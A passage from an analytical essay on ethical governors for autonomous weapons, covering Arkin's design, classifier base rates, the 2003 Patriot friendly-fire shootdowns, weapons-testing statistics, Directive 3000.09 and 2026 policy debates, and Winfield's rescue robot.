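The governor depends on discrimination, which means telling lawful targets from people and objects that may not be attacked. Arkin explicitly assumes that robots will eventually be able to do this accurately, and to report how certain they are, despite the confusion of battle. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that the robot classifies situations correctly, since it must draw the relevant distinctions before it can apply any rule.

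High accuracy would not be enough on its own. Suppose a drone watches a town where 1 person in 50 is a combatant, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about combatants and about civilians. Of every 1,000 people, 20 are combatants and 980 are civilians. The classifier correctly flags 19 of the combatants. It also flags 5% of the civilians, which is 49 people. That makes 68 people flagged, and only 19 of them, or about 28%, are combatants. The same sum in probabilities is:

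(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Civilians so outnumber combatants in the town that the classifier flags more civilians than combatants, even though it flags most combatants and only a small share of civilians. Where half the people are combatants, the same classifier would be right about 95% of those it flagged. To do equally well in the town, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1 civilian in 1,000, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate.

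If engineers work out the robot's certainty from test images in which half the people are combatants, it will report 95% when the true figure in the town is 28%. A governor with a 90% certainty threshold would then let all 68 attacks through. The designers can correct for this if they know how common combatants are, but in a counterinsurgency the army is often trying to find that out.

Arkin's design partly addresses this problem. When certainty is too low, the robot can move or wait to get a better look, since it has no life to protect. A second look with the same accuracy would again flag about 18 of the 19 combatants but only 2 or 3 of the 49 civilians, raising the share of combatants to about 88%. This works only if the errors on the two looks are independent. A farmer carrying a long tool on his shoulder, for example, looks like a man with a rifle both times for the same reason.

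Another answer is to use robots only where almost everyone is a combatant. Lin and colleagues discuss zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. This restriction would certainly reduce the risk to civilians, but some may still be inside a designated zone. One of the two kill zones in Arkin's own simulation contained a hospital and an occupied apartment building.

### Enemies who know the rules

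The arithmetic so far treats the classifier's 95% accuracy as fixed, but in war it depends partly on the enemy. Suppose the 20 combatants in the town hide their weapons and dress as farmers, so that the classifier catches only 10 of them. It still flags 49 civilians by mistake, and the share of combatants among those flagged falls to 17%. A commander might lower the threshold until the robot catches 19 combatants again. If that meant flagging 20% of civilians, the robot would flag 196 of them instead of 49, and only about 9% of its targets would be combatants.

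An enemy can also exploit the prohibitions. Anyone who learns how the governor treated the funeral knows that a cemetery is a safe place to gather. Human armies face the same problem, since fighters have long hidden near churches and hospitals. But a human commander can suspect a ruse when a supposed funeral lasts three days.

Surrender is harder still, as Sparrow argued in 2015, because recognising it means working out what a person intends. The governor's rules treat whether a target has surrendered as already known. Fighters who have studied the governor could raise their hands, wait for the robot to stand down, and then open fire. The laws of war forbid this trick because it endangers everyone who surrenders honestly afterwards. If it works a few times, the army has a strong incentive to make the robot less ready to accept a surrender, and the robot may then kill people who are really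 surrendering.

Arkin's best reason here is that a robot nobody minds losing can accept every surrender, even if some turn out to be fake. This is a good reply when the robot is alone, but not when there are soldiers beside it. Lin and colleagues also point out that a military robot may cost anything from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that one that never defends itself is easy to capture and reprogram. An army would therefore be under pressure to restore some of the self-protection that Arkin wanted to leave out.

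### Discrimination and proportionality

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, doubts that robots will be able to discriminate well enough. One of his examples, reported by Lin and colleagues, is a child pointing an ice cream cone at a robot on patrol in a city. He was responding to a suggestion that robots should target only weapons, not the people holding them. That would help only if the robot could tell a gun from a cone, which is still a problem of discrimination.

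Arkin answers that soldiers also make this mistake, often because they are frightened. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot that does no worse than a soldier may be good enough for the moment. This standard is reasonable, since nobody demands that a new ambulance driver never have an accident. But applying it requires measuring both error rates under similar conditions, and Arkin's demonstrations did not test the weapon that way. Arkin lists better discrimination between combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. A robot's mistake can also spread further than that of one nervous soldier who takes a cone for a gun, because it can recur in every robot running the same software.

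Sharkey makes a similar complaint about proportionality, the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) agrees and finds that no known ethical governor could make the inference this requires. Arkin's governor produces an answer only because people have already supplied the necessity score and the table. A robot may need a numerical threshold for acceptable harm, but the law doesn't give one. Lin and colleagues ask whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will also die, or if the attack will do $10 million of needless damage.

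Within the proportionality step, the objection applies more strongly to deciding whether to attack than to choosing how. Weighing the convoy against the lives in the taxi takes a judgement that the software does not make. But if people have already decided to attack, a program that compares hundreds of release positions and finds the one that spares the hospital could save lives without a theory of what "excessive" means. An army could use that part of Arkin's design and leave the decision to attack to a human.

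### Whose rules they are

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects that the military controls the constraints that are supposed to restrain it. In Arkin's design, the army writes the rules of engagement, sets the certainty threshold and scores each target's military necessity. If it scores every target at 5, the table no longer rules out any level of collateral damage, although the prohibition on damaging hospitals still applies. If the governor still blocks an attack, two people can override it.

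Arkin can point to the safeguards. The two-key rule makes it harder to tamper with the robot's laws of war, and the responsibility advisor shows operators which rule they are about to break. Operators must also put their names to the decision, which could be an improvement on a chaotic battlefield where nobody later admits to giving an order. He could add that soldiers also learn the laws of war from the army that sends them to fight.

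A soldier, however, can refuse an order for reasons the army did not give him. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and it refuses. With Arkin's positive override, two officers could make it attack anyway. The override may save soldiers' lives if the sensors are wrong. But if they are right, the robot kills the children, and its refusal has only delayed the attack and left a record of who authorized it. Most respondents to Arkin's survey with Moshkina wanted a robot to be able to refuse an unethical order, but they probably did not have in mind a refusal that officers could override.

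Two keys also protect much better against one rogue officer than against an institution that has changed its position. They may not protect against an enemy who captures the robot. Changing a single field in the governor's records turns a prohibition into an obligation, and researchers later showed on a laboratory robot how easily a protective rule can be reversed.

Matthias is right that the governor is not an independent check on the army, though it was never meant to be one on the tool view. It can help an army that wants to obey the laws of war do so more consistently, but it gives civilians very little protection from an army that does not. Alston makes the related charge that years of Defense Department funding for research on the governor helped soothe the consciences of people who want to minimise their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's.

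### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that only follows rules cannot exercise it. In their view, good judgement includes seeing when a rule does not fit the case, and no further rule can fully capture that ability. They also thought that a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

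Arkin replies that he does not need to capture all of morality, only a "bounded morality". According to Park, Arkin argues that battlefield ethics are easier to put into a machine than the ethics of ordinary life. Much of the work is already done, because the laws of war are written down and rules of engagement are supposed to be clear enough for a nineteen-year-old to follow under fire. Lin and colleagues agree that such rules can stand in for a full morality, at least for now.

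But lawyers still argue about what the written rules mean. Sarah Knuckey, who comments on Arkin's book in Park's synopsis, points to a decade of heated debate over basic concepts such as when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. A boy of twelve might carry ammunition to a machine gun because his uncle told him to. Arkin's formulas can deal with him instantly once someone has decided whether "TargetDiscriminated" is true of him, but that decision is the hard part. The formulas make the reasoning look more complete than it is, because applying their terms requires answers to the hard moral questions.

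Lin and colleagues recommend combining rules with machine learning, so that a robot can gain something like experience of cases its programmers did not foresee. Learning would probably help the robot in the case of the boy, but the design would lose the main attraction of Arkin's rules, which is that anyone can read them.

The objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser shows that any list of rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. It does not refute Arkin, who claims only that a robot would make mistakes less often than a soldier. His cautious default supports that claim, since the robot will hold fire in many of the cases that do not fit the rules. Holding fire does little harm in a raid on a suspected hideout, but it could do great harm if the robot were guarding a village against a massacre, where the missing judgement would matter just as much.

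The point about reasons has no bearing on whether designers can make the robot's behaviour reliable. It is still a serious argument for having a human decide, because the family in the taxi may care a great deal whether someone weighed their lives.

### What the halting problem does and does not prove

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to prove that no machine can always act morally, even when it has all the facts and one choice is clearly right. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

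Suppose there were a perfect checker that could take any program and any input and correctly determine whether the program would stop. We could then build a second program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the result is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the result is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops if the checker's result was no and runs for ever if the result was yes. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

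Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem. An engineer with a criminal past delivers the complete code for software that controls a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it could ever steer a train into a group of workers. But she might have written the software to run another program step by step and steer the train into the workers only if that program stops. To know whether the software is safe, the robot would have to know whether that program stops, and no method can settle that in every case. The same holds even if she truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly.

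In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software that drives convoys of cars, causing crashes that kill hundreds of people. The army sends drones to inspect the software in suspicious vehicles and to use deadly force only if that software is malicious. Any inspection method will fail on some programs, so the drone will sometimes kill innocent people, let a crash happen, or never reach a decision.

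The mathematics is correct, but it proves little about practical weapons. Englert and colleagues admit that the cases may be rare and artificial, because Turing's result shows only that every method fails in some case, not that it fails often or on software that anyone would install in a car. A drone could also treat any program as untrustworthy unless it can quickly show the program to be safe. This would be unfair to some innocent programmers, but it would be workable if the penalty were a roadblock rather than a missile. Arkin never promised perfection, so he can accept the theorem without giving up anything.

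The argument does not apply to the governor's own rules, because these are finite combinations of true-or-false statements, which a computer can always evaluate in a limited number of steps. Engineers can therefore verify this part of the system unusually well. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes researchers using model checking, a method that systematically examines the states a program can reach, to give guarantees about the ethical decisions in an autonomous aircraft's plans.

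Englert and colleagues make a better point when they warn that a government whose weapon had killed civilians could use their theorem to dismiss the deaths as a "*provably* unavoidable exception", even though the actual cause was a bad sensor or a carelessly set threshold. They would prefer that nobody developed such weapons. According to *Warfare* (2026), many countries still support a ban, while others want only to regulate how armies use the weapons.

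If countries do build such robots, Englert and colleagues want the manufacturer to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. A manufacturer could probably do this for the part of the governor that applies the rules, but not for the part that decides who is a combatant, because nobody knows how to write an exact specification of what a civilian looks like. An army has to rely on testing for that part.

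## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the testing of autonomous weapons

Arkin's team tested the ethical governor only in a simulator. The US Army used Patriot, its ground-based system for shooting down missiles, in the 2003 war in Iraq. Patriot batteries there destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard.

Patriot's software sorted objects in the sky by rules its designers had chosen, and it did not learn from experience. The crews' job was to protect coalition troops, and neither of the two main investigations blamed enemy interference for the shootdowns. If people can give a machine whatever purposes they like, doing so should be easiest with a machine like this.

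### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, a Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to find out whether the object was friendly, got no reply, and fired.

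Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by the way they flew and by other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to that query. In simplified form, the rule was:

FlightProfileFitsMissile AND NoFriendlyReply

The designers had based the first condition on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made it so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met it. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. But a battery that fails to recognise a real missile may lose its radar and its crew, which is a reason to make such a rule broad. The second condition was supposed to protect friendly aircraft that met the first.

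The query system is called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A ground station sends a signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically. IFF has several modes, two of which mattered that night. One of them, Mode 4, is encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because its power supply had failed in a way that did not show in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission.

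Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft in Iraq used. It could have served as a backup, but the battery did not have the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this limited contact might explain the missing codes. It also left the crew with poor information about what else was flying nearby. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer decided when to fire.

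The rule treated silence as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a dead power supply is silent too. The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had taught this crew to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

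### The F/A-18 and a third mistake

The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White instantly as he flew the F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Less is public about his death than about the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war, but its full report is classified. Its public summary says that Patriot misidentified one of the two aircraft, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other as an attacking ballistic missile. The summary does not say how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on White, and it warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

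In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Fox News adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first, and that the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

The Defense Science Board identified three general weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise", because it had done so in many training exercises. The investigators were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, the way Patriot operated was poorly suited to this war, since it was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software.

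### Why a rare error was likely

Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board describes this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. There were about 60 Patriot units, so they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Suppose that was the true chance of a wrongful shootdown on each flight, and that flights were independent. The chance of getting through the war without one was then:

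(1 − 1/20,500)^41,000 ≈ 0.14

At that rate, Patriot had an 86% chance of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft. A version ten times safer would still have had about an 18% chance.

The Patriot made a fatal mistake on only one flight in 20,500, but that small error rate applied to a very large number of friendly flights. The drone classifier had the same problem in the town where few people were combatants. Of the Patriot's eleven targets, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was friendly, which is a terrible record.

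The Defense Science Board says that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system with operators who trust it. In a war with 200 incoming missiles and only 500 friendly flights, Patriot would look excellent with the same software and crew. At one error per 20,500 flights, it would probably shoot down no friendly aircraft, while any hesitation might let missiles through.

Even in Iraq, Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Those missiles could have killed many people, so the system's speed, which led to the deaths of three airmen, may also have saved lives on the ground.

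### Whether people or the machine failed

The British board listed eight contributory factors: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, IFF procedures, the fault in the Tornado's equipment, aircraft routing, and misleading instructions to aircrew. Ivor Caplin, the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, though he gave the misidentification as the immediate cause (Caplin 2004). The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares the accident to several holes lining up in Swiss cheese.

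On the tool view, these were human failures of design, training and doctrine. People wrote the criteria, shipped the radios late, and planned flight routes without considering where the Patriot batteries could fire. The tool view is right about the causes, since we can explain everything Patriot did that night without supposing it had any purpose of its own.

This view of the accident is also useful because it shows people what to repair. The recommendations after the inquiry included checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off, a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail, and closer coordination over airspace. An investigator who blamed only "the algorithm" would have missed them all.

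But the tool view does not make the weapon more reliable. Most of the people involved followed their instructions. The ground crew tested the IFF, the pilot kept to the published speed and height, and the Patriot crew obeyed the rules of engagement. Each controlled one part of the system, and none wanted the result. Samuel could say, as he said to Wiener, that nothing came out that people had not put in, but that would do little to reassure the relatives of the two airmen.

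People also wanted Patriot both to protect troops on the ground and to spare friendly aircraft. These purposes conflicted, because firing early helps protect the troops but waiting helps spare the aircraft. By training crews to fire early, the army in effect chose how much risk to place on friendly pilots, with a different war in mind.

Human approval is not a sufficient safeguard, since at least in the case of the Tornado, a human decided to fire. The crew could have refused, but the symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply both came from the battery's own equipment, and they had no other source to check them against. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and SpaceNews read its summary as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy. But more control would help only if operators also had more time or better information, because otherwise they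 could only agree with the machine or guess.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar mistake made without an autonomous weapon. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He concludes that humans must keep making the lethal decisions in ground combat, because machines cannot judge what people intend there.

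Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in settings such as high altitude and structured airspace, where he thinks sensors can easily tell targets apart. The shootdowns are evidence against this, since the Tornado was following published procedures through controlled airspace and the computer still mistook it for a missile. His own story also weakens his case for human judgement, because he had several sources that agreed and all of them were wrong. He is more convincing when he suggests that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, and such software could also have helped the Patriot crew.

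### What a clean test record proves

Testers usually cannot prove that a weapon never fails, but they can put a limit on how often it fails. Let p be the chance that it fires wrongly in one trial. If the testers run n independent trials, the chance that they see no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose they want to show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000. They need so many trials that a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through all of them cleanly only 5% of the time:

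(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The 95% means that a weapon with that failure rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time, not that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being good.

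An error rate of 1 in 10,000 flights would not have been good enough for Patriot. Over the coalition's 41,000 sorties in the war, it would have led to about four shootdowns, twice the actual number. To show that a new version was better than the wartime rate of 1 in 20,500, testers would need about 61,000 flights without a mistaken shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war. They would learn almost nothing about errors this rare from a test programme of 300 flights, because a Patriot with the wartime error rate would complete it without a mistake 98.5% of the time.

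A computer can simulate 30,000 flights overnight. But the trials have to be independent, and 30,000 nearly identical flights are closer to one trial than to 30,000. A simulator also contains only the faults its programmers thought of. If every simulated Tornado responds to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, the system is never tested on one that fails to respond.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a weapon wrongly fires on 1 in 100,000 friendly aircraft whose IFF works, and on 1 in 100 whose IFF is dead. The weapon is the same in every row of the table.

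| Conditions | Share of flights with dead IFF | Overall rate of wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|
| Test range | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| War with poor maintenance | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Enemy blocks all replies | all | 1 in 100 |

A tester who measured 1 in 50,000 on the range would have been correct. In the second row, bad luck and bad maintenance make the weapon 25 times more dangerous. In the last row, an enemy has chosen the conditions. A low failure rate in testing gives little protection against an enemy who knows what makes the weapon fail, because the enemy can cause the fault whenever it is useful.

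Testing is still useful, because one well-chosen trial can reveal more than thousands of routine ones. A test in which an aircraft with its IFF switched off descended towards a Patriot battery might well have exposed the problem that killed the Tornado's crew. But someone has to think of that test, and someone has to act on the result. The army already knew from exercises that Mode 4 was unreliable.

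A mathematical proof that Patriot's software applied its classification rule without error would not have saved the Tornado either, because the aircraft met the rule's criteria for a missile. The designers' specification was wrong for the conditions, and verifying the software against it would only have confirmed that the software would make this mistake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets that an operator has selected. Patriot in 2003 was hard to place in either category, because the computer labelled the target and the crew approved the launch.

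The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It therefore allows for missile defences that must react within seconds, and for a commander to decide that activating a weapon and choosing the area where it searches for targets is enough judgement.

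The directive requires rigorous verification of each weapon's hardware and software, and realistic trials that include a search for behaviour nobody anticipated. This testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

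The definition of failure is broad enough to cover almost everything that went wrong in Kuwait. It includes human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, poor communications, unanticipated situations, jamming, decoys and spoofing, in which an enemy feeds a weapon false signals. A shootdown of a friendly aircraft counts as an "unintended engagement". Operators must be trained in the weapon's limitations, and its display must be easy to understand. If the army had met these requirements in 2003, the Patriot crew would at least have known more about false alarms.

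The directive gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It expressly rules out minimising risk by never engaging a target. That exclusion is sensible for a weapon that protects people, because a Patriot that never fired would have let nine missiles through. But without a figure, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether "sufficient confidence" means 300 trials or 30,000.

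Testing continues after the army fields the weapon. If engineers change the software, they must test it again to make sure that its safety features still work, and officials must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more trials. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, which conflicts with the demand for retesting. An army that finds an enemy exploiting a fault wants to send out a correction the same day, but it cannot run 30,000 new trials by then. It has to assume that most of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

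Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. A system like Patriot would probably fall under one exemption or the other. It would still have to pass the tests, but the kind of weapon that killed the three airmen would escape the most senior review. The exemption has a good military reason, since a weapon must fire quickly to stop an incoming missile, but that doesn't justify reviewing it less carefully years beforehand.

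The directive restricts how the military acquires weapons but does not rule out any type of weapon. Officials said this when they reissued it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

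### The changes ordered in 2026

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update it, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, which had never had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

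Just Security described the update as still pending in July and argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The wording matters more now that the Pentagon demands the right to use AI companies' models for all lawful purposes.

The memorandum keeps the emphasis on testing and orders officials to submit standard methods for it within 120 days. It also calls for AI systems to be "robust", which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones outside the conditions the system was designed for. That is the right goal after Kuwait, but a count of trials without failures cannot show that a system meets it. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and a programme manager in a hurry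 may find it easier to measure speed than robustness.

Military doctrine was moving toward more autonomy that year. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply is compatible with the guidance because it concerns current systems, but having a crew in the loop did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns.

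A survey published in October 2026 gives some evidence of how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four reported requirements that were not in line with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

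Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Still, monitoring is how an army would discover that conditions no longer matched those in its tests. If the people building a system do not know who will monitor it, a good test result may go out of date without anyone noticing.

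### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument within two years. The conference did not agree to make the instrument binding, but Anews reports that the group may recommend a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

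Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners were much less pleased. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting to negotiate actual rules, and in October 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

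The United States and Russia had already weakened a draft in September. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report, says they secured the removal of requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a human verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a longer Ukrainian account of the same report, says this took about 15 hours on the last day. Each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. These details come from unnamed people with knowledge of closed meetings.

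Advocacy groups told CNA that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons. The American government has given its own reasons elsewhere. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects a "globalist" scheme to control AI and intends to keep its technological lead. According to the June memorandum, competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon's targeting guidance cites the speed of war and the progress of American adversaries.

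The argument from speed is strong in missile defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to decide. It is a weaker reason to remove human verification from every kind of attack, including attacks on buildings when there is time to check. A better argument against the word "reliably" is that a government should not promise what it cannot verify, and no state can show by testing that a weapon will be reliable against an enemy who chooses the conditions. But this gives a government as much reason to limit where it uses the weapon as to delete the word.

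The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of the rest. Banning unpredictable weapons would give armies a strong reason to test weapons before fielding them, since they would have to show that they know what each weapon will do.

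How much a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would achieve depends on what "unpredictable" means. An engineer who knew Patriot's rules and the Tornado's flight path could have predicted how the system would classify the aircraft, but the crew could not, because they did not know that its IFF was not working. If "unpredictable" refers to the software, the ban would not cover even a fully automatic Patriot. If it refers to the results of using the weapon in a particular place, the same battery might be lawful where there are many incoming missiles and unlawful where there are many friendly aircraft.

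The prohibition on targeting people has a similar gap, since it would not cover Patriot, which was aiming at what its computer had labelled a missile. Apparently it would not cover a more recent case either. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* describes a Russian drone strike of July 2026 that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators for The New York Times reported that human operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software then picked the target, which the investigators believe was a group of propane tanks. Because neither weapon had to select a person to kill one, deaths like these would fall mainly under the restrictions the Red Cross wants for all other autonomous weapons. Those restrictions would have to cover where an army may use a weapon and who might be nearby.

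## A robot built to protect people, and how its rule was reversed

The Patriot shootdowns involved no known tampering. The effect of tampering is easier to see in a simpler machine built to help people. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built a robot that steps in to keep a person out of a hole. He and another colleague later built a robot that helps a person win a game, then changed one line of its code so that it made her lose.

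### Simulate, score and choose

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, used small mobile robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Robot A, named after Isaac Asimov, had to reach a goal on the other side of a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot H, which stood in for a person, drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole.

Robot A's software contains a "consequence engine", which runs twice a second. Starting from both robots' current positions, it simulates the next 10 seconds for each action that A could take. It then gives each result two danger scores, one for A and one for the person, and uses them to choose an action. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to test 30 possible actions.

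Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a case in which a person is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
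| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her, because a collision is less dangerous for her than falling into the hole.

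Unlike Arkin's governor, Winfield's rule can make the robot leave its own task and take a risk to help someone. Asimov's fictional first law similarly forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

### One person in danger, then two

Alone in the arena, robot A avoided the hole every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, drove into H's path and made it swerve away, then continued to its goal.

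Robot A did much worse when a third robot, H2, joined H and both started at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, it rescued one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs. The engine started afresh every half second, and when both proxies were in equal danger its scores favoured neither, so A tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. A New Scientist report quoted by Gizmodo misleadingly says that in those 14 runs the robot wasted its time "fretting" over the decision.

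The successes in this trial depended heavily on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A went toward that one. If their starts had matched perfectly, A might have dithered every time.

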